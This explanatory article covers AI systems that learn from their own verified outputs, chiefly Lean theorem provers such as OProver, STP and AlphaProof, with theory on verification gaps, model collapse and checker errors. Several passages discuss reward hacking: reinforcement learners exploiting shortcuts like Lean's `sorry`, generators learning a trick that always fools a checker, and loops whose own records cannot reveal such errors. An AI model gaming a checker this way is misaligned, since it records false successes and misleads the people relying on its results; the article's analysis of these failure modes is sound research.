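# Feedback loops in systems that learn from their own verified outputs

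## How a system learns from its own verified outputs

Some AI systems improve by learning from their own successes. They produce many candidate results, such as proofs or computer programs. An automatic procedure tests each candidate, and the system uses the ones that pass in its next round of attempts. Automated theorem provers are the clearest case, because a computer can check a formal mathematical proof completely, down to the basic rules of logic. Systems that search for programs and AI agents that write software work the same way, but with weaker tests. The method is attractive because people supply only problems and a test, not answers, and the system makes its own training examples.

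The generator proposes candidates. Today it is usually a language model, often with a search procedure around it. The checker automatically accepts or rejects each candidate. It can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, or a second model trained to give grades. Accepted results go into a store. The system can train the generator on the store, or use it as a library of proofs, programs and lemmas (theorems used mainly to prove other theorems) to look up and use in later attempts.

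### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of mathematics people write in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

Work in Lean starts from a formal statement, a sentence in Lean's language with one exact meaning. Its proof, called a proof term, is also an expression in that language. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give a very small example: if P implies Q, and P holds, then Q holds. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The whole proof term is `fun f p => f p`, which takes such a function f and a proof p of P, and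 applies f to p.

Few people write long proofs this way. They mostly use tactics, commands that run small programs, and the tactics build the term for them.

The kernel is the small program inside Lean that decides whether a term proves its statement. For the example above, it works out that f turns proofs of P into proofs of Q and that p is a proof of P, so f applied to p must be a proof of Q. It then compares this type with the statement the user wrote. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, describes this comparison as the step that establishes whether a theorem's proof is correct. The rest of the system can be large and complicated. According to Lean's documentation, a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the tactic still has to produce a term that the kernel accepts. The same is true of a language model's mistakes, because the kernel checks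 every term the same way regardless of its source.

Proofs also build on one another. Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count, and any new proof can cite them. A proof that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite the library's version, and the kernel only has to check that the theorem is applied correctly.

Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the choices a prover faces at each step: which lemmas to use, which inference to try, and how to split the problem into parts. If there are 30 plausible choices at each step, a particular 20-step proof is one of roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible paths. The checker only has to follow the 20 steps it is given, although a single step can hide a long calculation, so checking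 is not always instant. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* argues that a checker should be small, simple and readable, whereas provers tend to grow large because, by results of Gödel and Turing, no prover of bounded size is general enough.

### One turn of the loop

The parts work together in OProver, a language model for writing Lean proofs. David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues (*OProver*, 2026) built it in two sizes, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and gave it a store of accepted proofs that had grown to 6.86 million.

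A turn begins with a pool of formal statements. For each one, the system searches the store for accepted proofs of similar statements and gives them to the model, which writes a complete proof. Lean then checks the proof. If it fails, Lean returns error messages, such as an unknown name or a goal still open, and the model revises. For each revision, the model receives only its latest attempt and the errors from it. This continues until Lean accepts a proof or the model reaches the revision limit.

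Newly accepted proofs join the store, where the next search can find them. The system also cuts the successful and unsuccessful attempts into small training examples, each pairing a failed proof and its error messages with the revision that followed, and trains the model on them. A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Here the reward is zero unless Lean accepts the proof. This stage uses theorems that the model solves on some tries and misses on others. If the model never solves a theorem, every attempt earns zero and there is nothing to reinforce. The updated model then starts the next round of the loop with the larger store.

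On miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 competition problems at high-school level, the smaller model solved 79.5% of problems with 32 tries each before the first round, and 86.2%, 87.0% and 91.8% after the next three. The larger model went from 84.7% to 93.3% in two rounds. Each round changed both the model and the store, so these scores don't separate their effects. Ma and colleagues tested the retrieved proofs separately, in a setting where the model could not revise its attempts. Without them, the larger model's score fell by between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Revising in response to errors Lean reported raised scores more, by about five points on miniF2F.

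Searching longer is no substitute for learning, because the gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. On a benchmark of undergraduate theorems, doubling the larger model's attempts from 8 to 16 added 2.1 points, but doubling them from 128 to 256 added only 0.9.

### Origins

The method is older than language models. *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil, 2014) dates Josef Urban's MaLARea to 2007. MaLARea alternated between conventional provers and a simple statistical learner. The learner predicted which of thousands of known theorems would help with a new problem, the provers tried those, and every proof they found went back to the learner. The rationale was that finding out which facts prove a theorem takes so much computation that the result should be reused as much as possible. In a 2013 competition MaLARea solved 239 of 750 problems,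 against 135 for the runner-up. Blaauwbroek and colleagues credit it with introducing this re-learning from new proofs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gave the name expert iteration to a similar cycle for the board game Hex, in which a slow search finds good moves, a fast neural network learns to imitate them, and the network then guides the next search. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without it, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate only to 56%. AlphaZero used the same scheme and reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, according to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019). It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent, the conventional program Stockfish, examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi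 by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rules of a game determine who has won, so no separate checker is needed. In theorem proving, expert iteration now means repeated rounds of searching for proofs, keeping the accepted ones, and training the generator on them.

### Three places to keep the gains

A loop can store what it learns in the generator's weights, a library, or the checker. This choice matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

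Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A generator trained on accepted proofs makes better first guesses without looking anything up, even on problems that don't closely resemble any stored proof. However, nobody can identify the weights that came from a particular proof. If a wrong result enters the training data, removing its influence means returning to an earlier copy of the model or training again. For a prover, at least, bad weights do limited harm because they lie outside the trusted base, which is all the software and assumptions that must be right for accepted proofs to be trustworthy. A badly trained generator wastes computing time by proposing worse proofs, which the kernel rejects.

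Library entries stay separate, so people can read, recheck or delete them. A good lemma also shortens later work, since one citation replaces a whole stretch of argument. How much damage a bad entry does depends on how the system uses it. OProver shows stored proofs to the model as examples, and the new proof still has to pass on its own, so a faulty example can only mislead the model. When a proof cites a lemma, it depends on that lemma, and so does everything that later cites the proof. In ordinary logic, one false lemma is enough to prove any statement. Choosing the right entry also gets harder as a library grows. Blaauwbroek and colleagues note that without good selection, the number of possible deductions easily overwhelms a conventional prover, even on fairly simple problems.

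Changing the checker is less common in theorem proving. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes Milawa, a system with eleven proof checkers arranged in levels. Each one accepts kinds of proof step that the one below does not, so proofs can be shorter and take less time to find and check. A better checker helps every later attempt, whichever generator makes it. The checker is also the riskiest place to store anything, because a mistake there changes what counts as a success, and whatever the faulty checker lets through enters the library and the weights. To guard against this, Milawa required a proof that anything a higher checker accepts also has a proof that the lowest one would accept.

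### An invented example

This hypothetical example shows how reusing verified outputs can improve a system's results and why the improvement can stop. A prover attempts each of 1,000 problems 32 times per round and solves 100 of them in the first round.

Of the 900 problems left, 120 need a ten-step proof. At each step the generator has two plausible choices, only one of them right, so the chance of success is 1 in 1,024 for a single attempt and about 3% over 32 attempts. But one of the proofs accepted in round one contains a lemma that covers seven of the ten steps. With the lemma in the library, a proof needs only four steps, one to cite the lemma and three for the steps it doesn't cover. The chance of success rises to 1 in 16 for a single attempt and 87% over 32 attempts. The other 780 problems need ideas that none of the accepted proofs contain, and their chances stay practically zero.

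| Round | Unsolved at the start | Chance per attempt on the 120 | Newly solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,024 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 1 in 16 | 105 | 205 |
| 3 | 795 | 1 in 16 | 13 | 218 |

Without the lemma, round two would have solved about 4 of the 120 problems instead of 105. Round three solves a few more, although the prover has learned nothing useful since round two. These problems were already within reach, and the previous round missed them by chance. A fourth round would solve one or two more. To distinguish compounding from the effect of extra attempts, an experimenter has to compare the loop with the original generator given the same total number of attempts.

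If the lemma were false and the checker had accepted it by mistake, the table would look the same, but all 118 proofs from rounds two and three would be invalid.

### Sound checkers and right specifications

A false acceptance occurs when a checker approves a result that is wrong or does not do what people asked for. A checker is sound if it never makes a false acceptance and complete if it never rejects a good result. (In theorem proving, "complete" can also describe a prover that would eventually solve every solvable problem, which is a separate property.) In a loop, a false acceptance does far more harm than the rejection of a good result, because it stays in the store and the loop keeps using it. If a time limit makes the checker reject a correct proof, the system loses one result and can try again later.

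Lean's kernel comes close to soundness by design, although kernels are software and people have found bugs in them. De Moura warns in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut." One possible shortcut outside the kernel is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the editor marks a finished theorem as approved even if it relies on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. A separate command exposes the gap by listing the assumptions behind the theorem. A loop that skipped this step could fill its store with unproved results even if the kernel made no errors.

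Even a sound kernel checks only whether a given term proves a given formal statement. Whether that statement is the one people had in mind depends on the specification, which is the formal statement, test or score that stands for what they want. Suppose someone formalizes a conjecture about a number n and mistakenly assumes that n is prime, even and greater than 2. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows from the assumptions, and a short proof will pass. The kernel is correct to accept the proof, but the loop records a success even though the intended conjecture remains unproved. Training on that proof can teach the generator to look for contradictions in the assumptions instead of doing the intended mathematics.

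The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends its strictest check for them. A person writes the intended statements in a separate trusted file, a tool confirms that the submitted proof addresses exactly those statements, and several independently written kernels check the proof. This guards against tampering and against a bug in any single kernel. The check still depends on the person having written the right statements.

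## Why verified results can compound and how errors build up, in theory

A loop's gains compound only if checking a result is easier than producing it, the generator can just barely solve some of the unsolved problems, and solving those helps it solve others that are still beyond it. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong results, errors can compound in the same way, so the theory has to account for both.

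### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the first condition a precise form. Let J(f) be the average quality of a generator f's outputs, which is simply its success rate when every output is either right or wrong. Now discard the outputs that a checker g rejects and measure the average quality of the rest. The difference is the generation-verification gap:

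gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

Suppose a generator answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30% of all answers, a gap of 36 percentage points. The generator is then trained to produce answers like the accepted ones without the checker's help. If its success rate after training falls short of the accepted answers' by at most ε, one round raises the success rate by at least the gap minus ε. The gap is zero if the checker accepts answers at random. It is also zero if the generator always gives the same answer, because the checker then has no better answers to select.

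If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the gap on a problem that the generator solves with probability p is 1 − p. The gap is largest on the hardest problems, but these are also the slowest to learn from, because the loop needs about 1/p attempts to find a single proof and never finds one at p = 0.

Song and colleagues mostly studied models that grade their own answers, where a gap is far from guaranteed. On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models had almost no positive gap under any grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied.

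According to complexity theory, many kinds of problem have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. This is one reason checking can be easier than generating, but it doesn't apply to everything people ask of a language model. For recalling facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models check better than they generate only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training, and it cites other tasks where models generate better than they check. Formal proof avoids this problem because the kernel's ability to check doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

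### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that training a model on its own output, with no outside help, cannot create information the model did not already have. The model can still improve, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as "sharpening", in which training makes the model more likely to give good answers that it could already give but seldom did.

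A model that picks the likeliest word at each step can miss its most likely complete answer. In an invented example, a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20%. After B there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. The B answer is the most likely, but picking word by word starts with A and never reaches it. Sampling many complete answers, keeping the likeliest and training on it moves probability to the B answer. Huang and colleagues prove that once the best complete answer has a probability above one half, picking word by word finds it.

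The number of samples this takes depends on coverage, the probability the original model gives to the best answer. Huang and colleagues measure it by averaging 1 divided by that probability over the prompts. If the model gives the best answer one time in 50 on every prompt, the figure is 50. They prove that any method that only samples from the original model and reads its probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to this figure. For long answers, the figure can be extremely large. Methods that explore, by deliberately trying answers the original model rarely gives, can avoid this limit when the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

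All of this assumes that the answers a model rates highly are also good ones. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the likeliest of 50 answers often improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that it didn't help a model trained to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, because the model could not pick out its good answers. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated likeliest was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

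Each verdict from an external checker such as Lean can give the model information it did not already contain. But the generator still limits coverage. If it writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the loop needs around a million attempts to get its first example.

Succeeding more often is also different from succeeding at new kinds of task. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes the two using an agent that repairs simple logical programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, showing the agent counterexamples to its failed attempts reduced the number of calls to the checker, but the agent could complete exactly the same tasks as before. It could complete a new task only after its permissions changed, and a proof showed that no program allowed under the old permissions could have solved that task.

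### How gains feed later gains

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, model the loop over many rounds. In each round the model attempts n questions, keeps the correct answers and trains on them. A better model gets more answers accepted, so it has more data for the next round, which makes it better again. They prove that if the success rate is now x, then with high probability it will be at least F(x) after the next round. Without some small correction terms, the function is

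F(x) = 1 − k/√x

where k gets smaller as n grows, in proportion to 1/√n.

This example uses an invented value, k = 0.2. A model that starts at a 10% success rate has a guaranteed rate of 37% after one round, then 67%, 76% and 77%, where it stops rising. A model that starts at 4% has a guaranteed rate of zero. The dividing line is about 4.4%. Doubling the number of questions lowers this line to 2.1% and raises the ceiling from 77% to 85%. These rates are guaranteed minimums, so a model that starts below the line may still improve.

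The theory also assumes that all but a small fraction γ of questions have a chance of success not far below the average, and the guaranteed ceiling stays below 1 − γ. In the previous section's invented example, 780 of the 1,000 problems were practically out of reach, so the prover could not have passed 22% after any number of rounds.

One remedy is to move from easy to hard problems as the model improves. Liu and colleagues prove that this order gives a better guarantee than a fixed mixture when the steps in difficulty are moderate and there are enough samples. If a step is too large, too few answers pass verification for the model to learn from.

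*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also predicts that gains shrink over time. In its equations, a language model improves at a rate that depends on the gap between its ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions. Solving improves faster than checking, so the gap closes quickly at first and then ever more slowly. A wider initial gap leads to a better final result. Sun and colleagues chose the equations because they fit the data, without deriving them from how networks learn, and the equations describe a model that grades itself. *OptProver* (2026) reports a similar pattern in measurements of a prover, with the largest gain in the first round of expert iteration and smaller gains after it.

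Both theories describe learning through the weights. For a library of lemmas, a simple calculation shows what compounding would require. Suppose each accepted result brings r new problems within reach, on average, and the loop solves all of them in the next round. If the first round yields 100 results, later rounds yield 100r, 100r² and so on. With r = 0.5, the total approaches 200. With r above 1, each round yields more results than the last until suitable problems run out. A library can therefore be useful at every step and still produce only a bounded gain, and the value of r in practice can only be found by experiment.

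### Model collapse and filtering

Without a checker, repeated self-training tends to make a model worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described this effect, called model collapse. Sampling is part of the cause. If a generator uses a certain technique in one proof out of 100, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 proofs won't contain it. A model that learns only from a sample without the technique is unlikely to pass it on to the next model. Rare material disappears first, and each model's errors become training data for the next.

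Self-training does not always lead to collapse. According to the review in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data is kept, and whether new outputs replace the old data or add to it. Biased selection can speed up collapse, which matters here because a checker selects outputs.

Feng and colleagues studied how good a checker has to be in a simplified setting, where a generator labels examples as one of two classes and a simple classifier learns from the labels the checker accepts. With unlimited data, their result implies that the classifier ends up perfect if more than half of the accepted labels are right, and completely wrong if fewer than half are. A poor checker can therefore be enough. For example, if only 20% of the generator's labels are right, the checker has to accept right labels more than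 four times as readily as wrong ones.

That tolerance comes from having only two classes, where errors that fall evenly on both sides cancel and the majority wins, whereas wrong proofs don't cancel each other out. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model is not always a better checker. Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting good summaries from those Llama-2 had written.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens after many rounds if the checker is slightly wrong. Their generator estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, and their checker accepts data points that fall close enough to its own version of the equation. They proved that the estimate converges to the checker's version, provided the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the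 values the estimate converges to.

Suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is 9, and the checker's range centers on 10.5. Each round moves the estimate up until it settles at 10.5. The error shrinks until the estimate reaches 10 and then grows, so measurements that stopped before that point would show only improvement.

Yi and colleagues then tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own output, as rated by a checker trained on 60,000 real images. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without filtering, quality collapsed, and with weaker checkers, quality leveled off early or got worse. The improvement came from the checker's training on images the generator had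 not seen. Even the checker trained on all 60,000 images rejected hard-to-draw variants too often, which reduced variety.

A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so the store cannot drift toward false theorems, but it can still drift toward easy ones. The checker accepts the thousandth routine proof just as it accepts the first unusual one, and a loop that trains on whatever passes will train on far more routine proofs than unusual ones.

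### How much of the store is correct

Suppose the generator proposes N candidates and a share p of them are correct. The checker accepts correct candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. The store then receives Npt correct results and N(1 − p)f wrong ones, so the share of correct items in it is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table gives this share for a checker that accepts every correct candidate (t = 1).

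| Share of candidates that are correct (p) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9% | 99% |

With f = 0.001, the checker accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand. That is good enough when one candidate in ten is correct, but when only one in 10,000 is correct, the checker accepts about ten wrong candidates for every correct one. The false acceptance rate therefore has to be small compared with p, the fraction of candidates that are correct. Because p is lowest on the hardest problems, which are the ones people most want solved, the stored solutions to those problems are the least reliable.

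The average accuracy of the stored results can hide this. Suppose a loop keeps one accepted result for each of 1,000 problems, where p = 0.1 for 900 of them, p = 0.0001 for the other 100, and f = 0.001. About 8 of the 900 easier results and 91 of the 100 hard ones would be wrong. About 90% of the stored results would be correct, but most of the apparent breakthroughs, which are the results for the hard problems, would be wrong.

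More computation does not make an accepted result more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that when a system picks at random among accepted candidates for a problem, its chance of being right is the share above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts any candidate. Extra attempts raise only the second factor. On the hardest problems in the table, with f = 0.001, 1,000 attempts produce at least one acceptance 67% of the time and 5,000 attempts almost always do, but the accepted result is still right only 9% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programs that had to pass limited software tests. They treat proof checkers as the exception, with f = 0. That is nearly right for a kernel alone, but when a theorem is misstated, no candidate delivers what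 people wanted, so p is zero and every acceptance is false.

Asking the same kind of checker again may not help either, because its mistakes tend to repeat. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can even make the store less accurate. Suppose half of all candidates are right, and a single judge accepts each of those 90% of the time. A third of the wrong ones each pass a judge 60% of the time, and the rest never pass. With one judge, 82% of the stored answers are correct. A majority vote among very many such judges accepts nearly every right answer but also nearly all of that third of the wrong ones, so the share falls to 75%.

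The formula treats f as a constant, but f is an average over the wrong candidates the generator proposes, and training changes those candidates. Suppose that in the hardest row, one candidate in 1,000 uses a trick that always gets past the checker. After an idealized round of training, the generator produces only the kinds of answer the checker accepted, in their original proportions. It now uses the trick on that problem 91% of the time, and every wrong candidate passes. If the trick spreads to easier problems, where p is 0.1, and a tenth of the wrong candidates there use it, the correct share drops from 99% to 53%.

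Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze when this happens in reinforcement learning with a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. Two effects decide whether errors make up a growing share of accepted answers. The first never lowers the share, and it gets stronger as errors become more common. The second depends on whether training toward correct answers also pushes the model toward the errors. If it does, the share grows faster, and if it pushes the model away from them, the share can shrink. The reward rises in either case. They also prove that the loop's own records are identical whether or not errors are getting through, so no monitor that uses only those records can detect them. Detecting them requires an independent source of truth, such as an audit of a sample of accepted results.

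All these models also keep the checker fixed. A loop that can alter its checker needs a gate to decide which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the fully general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can avoid both false acceptances and missed improvements. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds a limit on long-run gains that applies to error-prone gates but not to sound ones.

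### False lemmas and bad examples

The formula gives the number of wrong items but not how much harm each one does. The harm depends on whether later results rely on the item or the generator only learns from it.

Suppose a faulty checker lets a library include the lemma that if n² is divisible by 4, then n is divisible by 4. The lemma looks plausible, but it fails for n = 2, where it implies that 4 divides 2. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 4 does not divide 2. Let Q be any statement. "4 divides 2" implies "4 divides 2, or Q," and since 4 does not divide 2, Q must hold. Every step is valid, so even a perfect kernel accepts the proof once the lemma is in the library. A generator that finds this argument has a short proof of every statement, including false ones, and a loop that rewards accepted proofs will reinforce the argument.

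Most false lemmas would at first do less obvious damage, through ordinary citations in other proofs. If each lemma independently has a 0.1% chance of being false, a proof that depends on 100 of them, directly or through other lemmas, has about a 90% chance that all of them are true. With 1,000 lemmas, the chance falls to about 37%. A theorem whose proof depends on a false lemma may still be true, but its proof in the library is no longer a reason to believe it.

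A bad training example makes some kinds of output slightly more likely, but many good examples can outweigh it. In Feng and colleagues' model, they do so even when nearly half of the accepted labels are wrong. The pattern of the errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall it or make it collapse.

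Contamination can also spread between the library and the generator. Deleting a false lemma and rechecking the proofs that cite it repairs the library but not the generator. If the generator was trained on those proofs, it may keep proposing similar ones. A sound kernel will reject them, but a test suite that still has the original gap will accept the same kind of mistake again.

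## Experiments that train a prover on its own proofs

A prover that trains on its accepted proofs almost always finishes with more solved problems than it started with. Some of the new successes may come from extra attempts rather than learning, and others from outside help, such as human proofs or another model's output. Experiments vary considerably in how well they rule out these two explanations.

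### Expert iteration against search alone

Polu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran an early test with a 774-million-parameter language model already trained on mathlib's human-written proofs. The model suggested one tactic at a time, and a search procedure chose which unfinished goal to work on next. In each round, the system ran one proof search for each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems, added the results to a growing pool, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the pool.

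With one search per theorem, the starting model solved 46.7% of the mathlib theorems held back for testing. After a first round of training on its own searches, which also taught it to estimate how much of a proof was left, the model solved 56.3%, and after eight more rounds it solved 62.6%. Progress was roughly logarithmic, so each extra point took more rounds than the one before.

To find out how much of this came from extra attempts, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that kept searching without retraining the model. The learning loop, expert iteration, also uses computing time for training and for searching the training theorems, so they extrapolated how the unchanged model would perform if it used all of that time for extra searches, though they didn't run them. Expert iteration did better than both the second loop and this estimate. Both loops started from the same model and the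 same human proofs, so outside data can't explain the difference between them, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons available.

In a second experiment, a program generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, spread evenly over seven levels of difficulty. An inequality's level depended on how many well-known inequalities the program had combined to make it. The model's training data included 100 proved examples, all of them easy. On the 800 problems at the hardest level, search alone solved none and expert iteration solved six, even though none of the proved examples came from that level.

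By the last round, the system had generated more than 90% of its own training data. The average length of its proofs of the training theorems had fallen from 4.8 steps to 4.0, while the number of theorems solved had risen from 17,390 to 19,476. It still could not reliably chain more than two or three difficult steps. The team wrote 327 competition-style exercises in Lean by hand to help it, but it solved only 100 of them.

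### The plateau

In theory, a loop stalls when too few of its attempts succeed. Dong and Ma (2025) measured this in *STP*. They took LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems machine-translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and translated it again for Isabelle, another proof assistant. When their Isabelle prover had solved 11.4% of the collection, they generated 2.5 million proofs for the 79,000 problems still unsolved. Only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000. Training on 131 proofs barely changes a model with seven billion parameters, so its success rate in the next round is about the same.

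Other systems had reached the same limit. Dong and Ma cite an earlier prover, InternLM2.5-StepProver, that proved 13.2% of the statements in LeanWorkbook by expert iteration. By then, 98.5% of the computing time it used to generate proofs produced no successful proof, and so gave it nothing to learn from.

The plateau is partly due to unprovable statements in the collection. Dong and Ma picked 20 unsolved Lean statements at random and checked them by hand. Thirteen could not be proved, for example because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimate that even a perfect prover would solve only between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection, a wide range because the sample is small. By that estimate, a prover stuck at 13% of the collection has solved between about 19% and 34% of the provable statements.

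### STP, a prover that writes its own exercises

Dong and Ma built STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) to escape the plateau by supplying problems of the right difficulty. One language model serves as both the conjecturer, which writes new statements, and the prover, which tries to prove those statements and the unsolved problems in the collection.

The conjecturer first learns from mathlib. It receives a lemma and a theorem whose proof uses that lemma, and learns to write another theorem from the same file that also uses it. During the loop, it receives a problem the prover has already solved, along with the proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover attempts each statement 32 times, and Lean checks every attempt.

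Both roles then train on the results. The prover trains on its correct proofs, but only for statements that it solves less than half the time, since it would learn little from the others. The conjecturer trains on those of its statements that the prover solved in one to eight of the 32 attempts. The conjecturer therefore has to write harder statements as the prover improves. For example, once the prover solves a statement 20 times in 32 instead of five, the conjecturer no longer learns to write statements like it.

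A conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty could produce hard statements that are messy or irrelevant, so STP filters its statements further. It keeps a statement only if the accepted proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer started from. It also drops the 20% of statements with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length, because these tend to be messy rather than deep. Finally, it gives more weight to statements that resemble the unsolved problems. Dong and Ma added this weighting after early runs in which the conjecturer drifted toward algebraic manipulation even when its starting theorem came from number theory.

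One starting theorem is that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. From it, the conjecturer generated the conjecture that (1 + x)<sup>2n</sup> ≥ 1 + x<sup>n</sup> for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved with similar techniques. A less natural conjecture is that a certain remainder is at most 1, although the remainder is always 0.

The prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it always had something to learn from. After 48 rounds in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The earlier figure of 13.2% came from a different system with a different starting model, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the conjectures add.

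Dong and Ma's own control runs are more informative. They ran expert iteration and repeated sampling with the same number of proofs per round as STP, and STP's total of solved problems rose faster than either method's. In Isabelle they also switched copies of the partly trained STP model to each of the two simpler methods, and STP's total again rose faster. STP solved more problems in the collection even though it made only about half as many attempts at each one per round, because it spends the other half of its attempts on its own conjectures.

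Training on proofs of the conjectures also helped on other problems. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model without those proofs, its score fell from 61.2% to 58.3% on the miniF2F competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem, and from 19.5% to 17.4% on the undergraduate theorems of ProofNet.

STP needs no new outside problems once it is running, but its Lean version began with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had already trained on proofs from another expert-iteration loop, partly on private data. The Isabelle version began with a general mathematical model, so it is a better test of the loop by itself.

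### AlphaProof and training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. A summary on DAIR.AI's teaching site, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, credits AlphaProof with three of the four, including the competition's hardest problem. According to the same summary, a language model turned about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to train on.

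In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe the search in detail because they rebuilt a small open version of it. A single network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, such as the two cases of a proof by induction, the system can search each part separately. The reward depends on the longest branch of the finished proof, so the system learns to prefer short proofs that split the goal into parts. It also chooses its training problems, spending less time on theorems it has proved several times in a row and on those it has never proved.

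When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem after this training, it runs a new loop for that problem alone. It generates variants of the statement, tries to prove them, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) relays examples of variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. Some variants are easier than the original, so AlphaProof proves a few of them, and training on those proofs may help it prove the original.

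DAIR.AI's summary reports a gain of about 15 percentage points from this extra training. Kripner and Straka say it uses 500 TPU-days per problem, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 500 days, compared with 80,000 TPU-days for the whole main stage of reinforcement learning. Applying it to all 244 test problems in miniF2F would take 122,000 TPU-days, more than that main stage.

The 15 points therefore reflect both learning and a very large number of extra attempts, and only a search with the same budget and no training could separate the two. Rute raised a similar doubt about DeepSeek-Prover. If the training loop has already tried the test problems many times, part of the prover's apparent skill at test time comes from those earlier attempts.

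AlphaProof also had outside help with the Olympiad problems. Four of the six ask for an answer before the proof, as in "find all functions such that...". The public model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers for these four, including the right ones, according to a passage from the AlphaProof paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). AlphaProof then had to prove that an answer was correct. Its researchers also report limits on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

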